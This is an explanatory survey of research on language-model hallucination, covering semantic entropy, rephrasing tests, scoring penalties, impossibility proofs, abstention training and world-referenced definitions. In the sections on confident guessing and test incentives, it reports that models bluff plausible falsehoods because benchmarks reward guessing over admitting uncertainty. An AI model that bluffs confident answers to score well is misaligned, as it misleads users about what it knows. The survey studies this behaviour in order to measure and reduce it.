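That procedure needs a list of correct answers, which a user with a new question does not have. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure that does without one. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when the same question is put to it repeatedly. The calculation has three steps:

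1. Sample several answers to the question, choosing tokens at random so that the answers can differ. Farquhar and colleagues used ten in their main experiments.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model judges whether two answers imply each other, given the question. For the capital of France, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong in the same group.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups:

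SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here c stands for a group, p(c) is the probability that an answer falls into it, and the sum runs over all the groups. In the simpler version of the method, p(c) is just the group's share of the sampled answers. Suppose a model answers the question about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature ten times, with these invented results:

| Meaning of the answer | Number of answers | p(c) | −p(c) ln p(c) |
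|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Fosse won | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Haruki Murakami won | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Annie Ernaux won | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Margaret Atwood won | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.09 |

The semantic entropy is 1.09. If all ten answers named Fosse, it would be 0, and if they named ten different people, it would be 2.30, the highest value for ten samples. Grouping the answers by meaning matters because a model can word the same answer in many ways. If all ten answers named Fosse but no two used the same words, an entropy computed from the exact wording would be 2.30, the same as if they had named ten different people.

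Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, it rated the right one as more certain 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy based on wording and 50% for chance. Some failures came from the step that groups answers by meaning. For example, when a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different meanings and wrongly signalled uncertainty.

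An answer can have a low score and still be false. If all ten answers named Murakami, the semantic entropy would be 0 whether or not Murakami was right. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and claim to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer depends on irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training text was wrong, so by their definition a model that always answers "Freud" is not confabulating.

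A model can also give a wrong answer consistently when it has learned the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, again looked for wrong answers to questions that a model could answer correctly when the prompt was neutral. They measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and counted an answer as certain if it passed the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In their main results, for two versions of Mistral 7B, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. Random noise does not explain these errors well, because many of the same questions produced them under two quite different prompts.

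### The rephrasing test

Kim and colleagues consider a model's knowledge and confidence together. Their audit found that 40% of papers count any factual error as a hallucination, however the model words it. In 15% of the papers, the researchers concluded that models need outside knowledge, and most had not checked whether different wording would remove the error. Yet 19 of the 24 authors surveyed considered it important to know whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies it.

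Kim and colleagues propose to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors. By "confident" they mean only that the model does not say it is unsure, whereas the 2025 study by Simhi and colleagues measured certainty from probabilities and repeated samples. They then test each wrongly answered question by asking it again in other words, with other instructions about the form of the answer, and with other settings for choosing tokens. The question gets one of three labels:

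- Semantic illusion: at least one attempt gives the right answer.
- Expressed uncertainty: no attempt is right, and in at least one the model says that it does not know or is unsure.
- Confabulation: every attempt is wrong, and the model never expresses uncertainty.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, a later study of the effect, describes the original experiments by Erickson and Mattson. Participants gave the mistaken answer 52.3% of the time, even though the researchers had warned them that some questions might be distorted. The error rate fell to 26.5% when the task was to judge the statement "Moses took two animals of each kind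 on the Ark" as true or false. People and models can both fail to use something they know, and wording affects how often this happens. The parallel is loose because the Moses question contains a mistake and the questions in the rephrasing test do not.

Kim and colleagues tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on closed-book questions from TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They asked each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with three instructions and five settings for choosing tokens. In a second version, they added a fourth instruction, which invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. They recommend about ten paraphrases, because the labels changed little with more.

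The table gives the share of wrongly answered questions with each label. It also shows how often methods that rely on uncertainty estimates corrected the errors they detected.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions, without the invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of questions, with the invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Errors corrected, without the invitation | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
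| Errors corrected, with the invitation | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

When the prompt invited the models to express uncertainty, they did so in place of most confabulations, but the share of semantic illusions hardly changed. So for most of the questions that these models never answered correctly, they could admit ignorance, and whether they did depended on the prompt. This fits the theory that models guess because nothing encourages them to abstain.

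The correction rates support the distinction between the two kinds of hallucination, but the comparison is partly circular. A question counts as a confabulation only if many attempts have failed, so further attempts are likely to fail too. Kim and colleagues reply that the correction methods were given only the original question, and that the gap also appears with methods that do not rephrase anything. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations, still a smaller share than for semantic illusions. Their reply answers part of the objection, but the same gap would appear if questions ranged from easy to hard, with no sharp line between facts a model can reach and facts it cannot.

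The labels also apply to a question across all of a model's attempts, while a user sees a single answer. Suppose a model first answers "Murakami" without hesitation, never gives the right answer, and says "I don't know" in a later attempt. The user received a confident falsehood, but the formal definition labels this expressed uncertainty, which is not a hallucination. If a model first says "I don't know" and later gets the answer right once, the label is semantic illusion, which counts as a hallucination even though the user received no false claim.

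### Two meanings of "confabulation"

For Farquhar and colleagues, a confabulation varies from sample to sample. For Kim and colleagues, its defining feature is that the answer stays wrong under every rephrasing. The two groups have an author in common, Yarin Gal, but their definitions can give opposite verdicts. Suppose a model first answers the Nobel question with "Murakami" and then answers it many more times, never expressing doubt:

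| The later answers | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes "Fosse", sometimes "Murakami" | confabulation | semantic illusion |
| A different wrong name each time | confabulation | confabulation |
| Always "Murakami" | not a confabulation | confabulation |

The sotorasib example fits the first row. When the model names the wrong variant, Farquhar and colleagues call the answer a confabulation, but under the rephrasing test it would be a semantic illusion, because other attempts give the right variant. The Freud answer fits the third row if the model never gives any other reply. Kim and colleagues would then label it a confabulation, a category they link to absent or inaccessible knowledge, even though the model errs because it learned a false claim too well.

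Both meanings are in current use. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes confabulated answers as arbitrary or inconsistent across repeated samples, which is close to Farquhar and colleagues' meaning. Detection rates for "confabulations" are therefore not comparable between papers that use different meanings of the word.

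### Could a lucky guess pass for knowledge?

In the rephrasing test, one right answer is enough to show that a model can reach a fact. That makes the test generous. If a model has no knowledge of the answer but has a probability p of guessing it on each attempt, its chance of being right at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the model is asked which month someone was born in and picks one at random. Then p is 1/12, and the chance of at least one right answer is 58% with ten attempts and 93% with thirty. These figures are too high for most models because real attempts are not independent, and a model that favours one wrong month will often repeat it. The chance is also much lower when the answer is an obscure name. But the full test combines paraphrases with instructions and token settings, so thirty paraphrases, three instructions and five settings make 450 combinations.

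Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not make the right answer more probable, which rules out accidental hints but not luck. They report that for the median semantic illusion, 17% of rephrasings succeeded with Gemma and 13% with Llama, or about five and four out of thirty. That is more than one lucky guess, but a model choosing evenly among six or eight candidates would do as well. Narrowing the options to six takes some knowledge, though less than most people would require before saying that the model knows the answer.

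Kim and colleagues treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on the share of facts that a model cannot reach, because further rephrasings can only turn confabulations into semantic illusions. This assumes that every right answer shows knowledge. If some right answers are lucky guesses, the share of facts the model cannot reach could be above that limit.

A stricter rule would reduce the problem. The 2024 study by Simhi and colleagues required six right answers out of six, which choosing months at random would achieve about once in three million tries. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) ask about each fact in four ways, two in each direction. For example, they ask where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They sample eight answers to each question and count the fact as known only if most of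 the answers to every question are right. At least half of the semantic illusions would fail a rule that required right answers to most rephrasings.

Calderon and colleagues use a separate test for whether a model's weights hold a fact. They give the model the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and ask it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. The model passes if most of its eight answers to either task are right. It is unlikely to pass by luck, but the text may contain clues, so the researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess.

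By this test, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro held 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. But they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts when they answered without writing out any reasoning, and 11% to 12% when they answered with reasoning. Most of their errors on these facts were therefore failures of recall, though this may not be true of facts that are harder to find than those in an encyclopedia. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they held but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they did not appear to hold.

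## Hallucination as a confident guess

When a model lacks a fact or cannot recall it, it often gives a specific wrong answer instead of saying that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such answers are guesses. They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and compare the models to students who bluff in an exam. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when he was born.

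They argue that a pretrained model makes such errors even if every statement in its training text is true. Developers could then train the model to abstain, they say, but most tests of models give no credit for abstaining. The group published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026 under a new title that emphasizes the tests, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

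### Judging a statement and generating one

The argument about pretraining compares generating a valid string of text with judging whether a given string is valid. Kalai and colleagues call the judging task Is-It-Valid. Half of its strings come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half are picked at random from all plausible errors. In their illustration, "There is 1 N in PIANO" is valid and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" is an error.

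A language model can take this test without extra training, because it gives every string a probability. If the probability is above a threshold, the model counts as judging the string valid. The threshold is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For a base model, meaning one fresh from pretraining, Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

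- Error rate: the probability that the model generates an error.
- Misclassification rate: the share of Is-It-Valid strings that the model judges wrongly. Tossing a coin would give 50%, and the factor of 2 turns that into an error rate of 100%.
- |V|/|E|: the number of valid strings divided by the number of erroneous ones. If most plausible strings were valid, a model that could not tell them apart would still rarely go wrong.
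- δ: the calibration term. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to strings above the threshold and the share of the training text that those strings make up.

The proof uses the set A of strings above the threshold. Twice the misclassification rate equals the share of the training text outside A plus the share of possible errors inside A. Each error inside A has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model's probability of generating an error in A is at least the share of possible errors inside A. The share of the training text outside A is within δ of the model's probability of generating something outside A, which includes both errors and valid strings. The valid strings contribute at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Adding these amounts gives the bound.

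Suppose a model has to name a birthday it has learned nothing about, and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as wrong, including the right one, and its misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

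A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, so the bound cannot rule it out. If the training text always gives the date, this model puts all its probability on a reply that the text never contains. Then δ is 1, and the bound drops below zero. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025), another member of the group, uses the same case to explain why the theorem needs a calibration term.

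Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining. If a model gave the strings above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions of the training text, and pretraining keeps adjusting the weights until no such easy improvement is left. Calibration usually means something stricter, a match between confidence and accuracy at every level of confidence. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that its confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning.

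### Facts that appear once

A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts systematic facts like these with arbitrary ones, such as the publication of *The Shining* in 1977. No pattern predicts that year, so a model can only learn it from text that states it.

Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many arbitrary facts are missing from a model's training data. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once estimates the probability that the next observation will be new. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, 800 about 40 celebrities and 200 about people who each appear only once. The singleton rate is then 20%, so about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people the text doesn't mention. A base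 model can only guess those birthdays. If the questions follow the same pattern as the text, it should get at least about 20% of the answers wrong.

The model may have memorised the birthdays that appear once in its training data. They matter only because they indicate how many other birthdays are missing from that data. The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. In the example, 200 of the 240 people, or 83%, appear once.

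The word "about" covers three corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 364 wrong dates, 2/|E| takes off half a percentage point. The next term depends heavily on N. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, a billion examples give a bound of about 19%, a million give about 8%, and the 1,000 statements above are too few to prove anything. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model need not do much worse than the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher bound.

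Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They observed that few titles of published articles seem to be missing from training text, so statistics alone do not force a model to invent references. Miao and Kearns studied how hallucination relates to calibration and to facts seen once in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). When they deliberately made models less calibrated by concentrating probability on facts the models had learned well, the models hallucinated less.

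Other errors occur because a model handles a task badly, not because a fact is rare. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. The general bound covers such errors too, because a model that handles a task badly will also misjudge whether strings about it are valid.

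The theory explains less about errors on common facts. Most of the errors that Calderon and colleagues found on Wikipedia facts were failures of recall, whereas the singleton rate concerns facts that never reached the model. The proofs also do not cover learned misconceptions, because they assume error-free training text, although Kalai and colleagues expect real text to raise error rates. They also acknowledge that the theory counts an answer with one false detail the same as an answer with ten, and that it does not cover errors that depend on what the user meant but did not write. Other critics object that calibration cannot correct a model's inaccurate representation of the world.

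### Why most tests reward a guess

The bound applies to base models, which few users interact with. Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how researchers score them.

Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model gives Jon Fosse a 60% chance of being the 2023 Nobel laureate in literature, answering "Fosse" earns 0.6 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Even guessing a birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Abstaining is therefore never the best policy, however low the model's confidence. If two models have the same knowledge and only one abstains when unsure, the one that always guesses will rank higher.

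Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, but under its grading instructions an abstention may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect

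p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for giving it, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. When t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3. A model that is 60% sure of Fosse would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. At 90% it would gain 0.6 points. The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would make answering worthwhile from 67% confidence.

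Some school exams, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, penalize wrong answers, and researchers have used such penalties in hallucination tests before. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to adopt them too, because a separate hallucination test has little influence while the well-known rankings reward guessing. They also want tests to state the confidence threshold for answering. If the penalty is secret, a model has no basis for matching its answers to that threshold, and the ranking depends on a number that only the examiner knows.

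### Scoring the same answers with a penalty

The *Nature* article compares GPT-5-mini with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA's short factual questions. The percentages in the first three rows below come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers. The remaining rows show the scores for those results under different penalties, in points per 100 questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
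|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini scores two points higher than GPT-5-mini, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5-mini would score lower than if it had abstained on every question, because it gives slightly more wrong answers than right ones.

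The comparison also slightly weakens the argument about incentives. OpenAI released a model that abstains on half of these questions and scores lower on accuracy as a result, so the rankings do not force developers to reward guessing. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The claim that evaluations influence which models developers build rests mainly on reasoning about what developers want.

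Rescoring is somewhat unfair to both models, since a SimpleQA question does not mention a penalty. The *Nature* article calls a rubric open if the prompt states the scoring rule and closed if it does not. Kalai and colleagues compared the two in a case study of four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to their code, each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points, which correspond to thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Under the open rubric, the models answered the questions again for each penalty. Under the closed rubric, the penalty could not affect the answers, so the researchers rescored the same answers for each penalty.

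This design can show whether a model acts on its own uncertainty. A model that does so should abstain more often as the penalty rises, and with a penalty of 3, at least three quarters of the answers it gives should be right. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. They also tested a simple remedy, asking each question twice and replacing the answer with "I don't know" if the two replies disagree. This would detect the conflicting birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave, but not a wrong answer that a model gives every time.

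### Proofs that every model must hallucinate

Several proofs appear to show that some hallucinations are mathematically unavoidable, in which case better scoring cannot remove them all. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a model as a computable function, a procedure that a computer can carry out and that always finishes. They represent the truth by another computable function, f, which gives the one correct output for each input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, however many examples it has trained on, its output still differs from f's for at least one input.

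The proof uses a method that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. It lists all the models of some kind, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and all the questions. It then defines the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model is wrong on the second question, and so on. The table shows this for three models and three yes-or-no questions.

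| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | no |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Each model gets at least one question wrong, and the construction also works for an infinite list. If an answer can be any string of text, there is always an answer that none of the models listed so far has given. The truth for each question can then differ from all of their answers, which makes every model wrong infinitely often. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own work. The theorem covers only models that learn from examples of inputs and outputs, so they exempt models that use outside sources such as databases.

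The proof's weak point is that it relies on a set of correct answers constructed to make the models fail. It does not show that facts about Nobel Prizes, or any other subject people ask about, have this form. Xu and colleagues do name real tasks that are too long for current models, such as listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50 there are more than a thousand trillion strings. A model that said the list was too long to write out would be hallucinating by their formal definition, though it would have told the user nothing false.

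*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens the theorem by constructing a single ground truth on which every model fails, but disputes the theorem's practical importance. A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still fail very rarely. For instance, there are infinitely many questions of more than a million words, but hardly anyone asks one.

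Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, add a proof about questions that no program can answer correctly in every case. The standard example is whether a given computer program will ever stop running. A model must be wrong about infinitely many programs, because if it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could correct it with a list of those cases and so solve a problem that Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. But the proof allows only the answers "yes" and "no". A system could avoid ever being wrong by running each program for an hour, then answering "yes" if it stopped and "I don't know" otherwise. Mohsin and colleagues object that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness", which is true, but a system can leave questions unanswered without stating anything false.

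### Validity against breadth

Another group of proofs concerns what a model loses by being cautious. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) consider a learner that receives valid strings one at a time and has to produce new ones. The learner also has a list of possible sets, one of which is the set of valid strings, but it isn't told which. They found an algorithm that eventually produces only valid strings, whichever set is correct. The algorithm succeeds by narrowing its range. Early on it generates too broadly and makes errors, and later it covers less and less of what is valid.

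Suppose the valid strings are whole numbers, either all of them or all except one. The learner sees valid numbers such as 4, 19 and 7, but never an example of an invalid one. It can eventually avoid errors by always naming a number larger than any it has seen, because it will at some point pass the missing one. But to cover every valid number, it must decide whether to include those it hasn't seen, such as 17, which may be the missing number or may appear later. Including every unseen number risks an error, while excluding them all omits valid ones.

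Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that this conflict is general. For most lists of candidate sets, no generator that works token by token can both avoid invalid strings and eventually cover all the valid ones. A generator can do both if it also learns from examples labelled as invalid, such as a label marking 17 as wrong. Pretraining provides no such labels, but Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training could, and that this could reduce hallucination without making a model's output too narrow.

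*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) found the same conflict under every formal definition of breadth in earlier work. Researchers have since asked how much breadth a valid generator can keep. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) measures it by density, roughly the proportion of valid strings that the generator covers. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) instead allows occasional hallucinations to gain breadth, and concludes that they can be made rare but not eliminated.

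### When a model may decline to answer

Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They point out that a system would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, did arithmetic with a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

This does not contradict the proofs, because the two have different requirements. The table shows how each applies to a model that answers "I don't know" to every question.

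| Source of the standard | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, formal definition | It hallucinates, because its reply differs from the correct output. |
| Xu and colleagues, discussion of practice | It never hallucinates, because it never answers. |
| Kalai and colleagues | It makes no errors but is not calibrated. |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | It makes no errors but has no breadth. |

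Xu and colleagues appear twice because they drop their formal definition when they discuss practice. They then accept that a model may refuse any number of questions, and claim only that if it answers questions it did not see in training, some possible truth would make it wrong. Kim and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations, so they would also say that the model in the table does not hallucinate.

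Whether hallucination is avoidable therefore depends on whether "I don't know" counts as a failure, and on how wide a range of questions the model has to answer. The database with a calculator is reliable because it attempts so few. A general assistant has to handle questions that nobody foresaw, and to know when to abstain, it needs to estimate whether its answer is correct. OpenAI observes that knowing when to abstain can be easier for a weaker model. A model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct.

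### Training a model to abstain

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested whether changing the training reward changes how often a model guesses. They trained two small models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and an adjustable amount r for "I don't know". Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The table shows the results for Qwen-3-4B on four-option multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

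| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 67.5% | 32.5% | not offered |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The model never abstained when the reward for abstaining was lowest, since even a blind guess among four options is good enough at that level. At the highest reward, wrong answers fell by 22 percentage points and right answers by almost 20, so 82% of the remaining answers were correct, up from 67.5%. A test that counts only right answers would show a drop from 67.5% to 48%, which is the disincentive to abstain that Kalai and colleagues describe.

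The right setting differed between models. The other model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstained on 78% of questions when the reward was 0 and on all of them when it was 0.3. Jha and colleagues used only about 100 test questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but these changes are far too large to be chance.

After reward training alone, Granite still never abstained on open-ended mathematics problems. It had almost never replied "I don't know" to them before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues then prepared the model with examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. After this preparation and the reward training, Granite got 35% of the problems right, got 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. Originally, it got about 50% right and 50% wrong.

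Jha and colleagues also tried replacing only the answers to questions the model had got wrong, which should have taught it where its knowledge ends. This worked worse than choosing which answers to replace at random. They blame the large share of abstentions in the training examples, about 60%. The model abstained on 44% of the mathematics problems, yet only 39% of the answers it gave were right, a lower share than before any training.

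## Hallucination as disagreement with a specified world

In Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. No such detective ever lived in London, so whether a model that gives this address is correct depends on whether its answer is compared with the stories or with history. Liu and colleagues argue that people should specify which world to compare an answer with before calling it a hallucination. They intend their definition, published in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, to cover the earlier definitions, which in their view differ mainly in what each treats as the truth.

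### The parts of the definition

To use the definition, a researcher has to specify four things:

- Reference world (W): the facts that count as true for the task.
- View function (V): the part of that world that the model can see when it answers.
- Conflict policy (P): the rule for which source wins when two sources disagree.
- Truth function (T): the rule that labels each claim true, false or unknown, given the world and the policy.

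The reference world has three components, W = (S, H, R). S is the set of possible states of the world, and H is the set of possible histories, such as instructions and earlier conversation. R is a set of rules that limit which states and histories can occur together. For the question about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, S contains facts from the prize announcements and news archives, H contains the question, and R includes the rule that the official records determine each year's winner.

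Let C(y) be the set of claims that a user can find in an answer y. The answer y to an input x is a hallucination, relative to W and P, if and only if

there is a claim c in C(y) such that T(x, c) = false.

An answer of any length is a hallucination if it contains one false claim. The Murakami answer makes two claims, and one of them, that he won the prize, is false. Ravichander and colleagues instead calculate the share of each answer's claims that their source does not support, so a biography with one wrong date scores much better than an invented biography.

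The view function does not affect the verdict on the claim about Murakami. The model answers from memory, without access to the prize records, but its claim is still false. The model's access to information matters for explaining an error, because a model that had no document needs a different remedy from one that misread a document.

The definition also applies to models that operate software. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user tells a model to click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The form has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons, but the model tries to click "Submit". The reference world is the web page's code, and the action falsely implies that a "Submit" button exists. If the model had identified the buttons correctly but chosen a bad sequence of clicks, Liu and colleagues would call that a planning error.

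### One answer under nine standards

The table applies the definitions to four versions of the Nobel question. In the first two, the model has no document. Its training text reported Fosse's prize in the first version, but in the second the only report falsely named Murakami. In the last two, the training text was right, but the context contains a forged press release naming Murakami. The user asks only who won, and the model gives the same answer every time without expressing doubt. "Yes" means the answer is a hallucination or, for Farquhar and colleagues, a confabulation.

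| Standard | No document: "Murakami" | No document, false report in training: "Murakami" | Forged release: "Murakami" | Forged release: "Fosse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues: unsupported by the source | no source | no source | no | yes |
| Huang and colleagues: conflicts with the facts or the user's text | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bang and colleagues: inconsistent with the training data or context | yes | no | no | yes |
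| Ravichander and colleagues: conflicts with the chosen source of truth | yes (Type A) | yes (Type B) | depends on the source | depends on the source |
| Farquhar and colleagues: wrong and arbitrary | no | no | no | no |
| Kalai and colleagues: plausible falsehood | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kim and colleagues: confident error, marked against the facts | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Liu and colleagues, if the prize records win | yes | yes | yes | no |
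| Liu and colleagues, if the document wins | no document | no document | no | yes |

The table omits Li and colleagues' set of valid answers because whether an output counts as a hallucination would depend entirely on what the researcher includes in the set.

Under Huang and colleagues' scheme, either name counts as a hallucination once the forged release is in the model's context, because "Murakami" conflicts with the facts and "Fosse" conflicts with the document. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) likewise classifies the correct founding year of Google as an intrinsic hallucination when the context gives a different one. A conflict policy removes this difficulty by making one source authoritative before anyone judges the answer. Bang and colleagues similarly advise developers to decide whether following the instruction or stating the facts matters more in a given application.

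Choosing a different reference world W reproduces some of the other rows. If W is the training text, the false report makes "Murakami" true in the second column, which matches Bang and colleagues' verdict. If W is the article, a summary that contradicts the article is a hallucination, as in the older work on summarisation.

No choice of W or P reproduces Farquhar and colleagues' row, because the formula does not depend on whether the model repeats its answer. It does not depend on the model's confidence either. Kim and colleagues observe that definitions of hallucination differ in what makes an answer incorrect and in how plausible or confident it has to be. Liu and colleagues' settings cover only the first difference. Kim and colleagues count the reply "I'm not sure, but maybe Murakami" as expressed uncertainty, not hallucination. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, the verdict depends on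 whether the reply contains the claim that Murakami won or only the claim that he may have. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hedged claims may need separate rules. Their definition therefore unifies the standards that compare an answer with a reference, but not those that depend on the model's confidence or consistency.

### Worlds in which every fact is known

Complete reference worlds are easiest to find in games and simulations, where a program keeps track of everything. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, built a test from three such environments:

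- Grid worlds: simple maps with rooms, keys and doors. Some have rivers that carry objects along, or floodwater that rises with each step. There are 33 levels and 839 questions.
- Chess: positions from real puzzles. The program plays 14 random legal moves from each position before asking a question, so that the model cannot rely on games it has memorised. There are 350 questions.
- Terminal: records of a model typing commands to complete 110 software tasks, with 529 questions. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, to produce the records because they expected it to leave longer and messier ones.

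They ask five kinds of question. Perceptual questions ask about something in the current view, such as the colour of a ball. Memory questions require the model to keep track of earlier observations. Causal questions ask why something happened or what an action would lead to, such as whether a chess move would put a player in check. Uncertainty questions test whether the model recognises when the evidence is insufficient. Compound questions combine several of these skills.

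A fixed rule compares each model's answer with a stored correct answer, so no human judges the answers. In the grid worlds, the simulator computes the correct answer from the state of the map, and in chess, a chess program computes it from the position. For the terminal, GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and their correct answers from the records and from data on how the files had changed. It also rated each question, and the researchers kept only those it rated fully answerable and difficult.

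The terminal method departs from the plan in the group's earlier paper to use labels "defined by construction, rather than via another LLM or human annotator". With the terminal labels, unlike the grid and chess labels, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if GPT-5.4 stored a wrong answer.

### Results by kind of question

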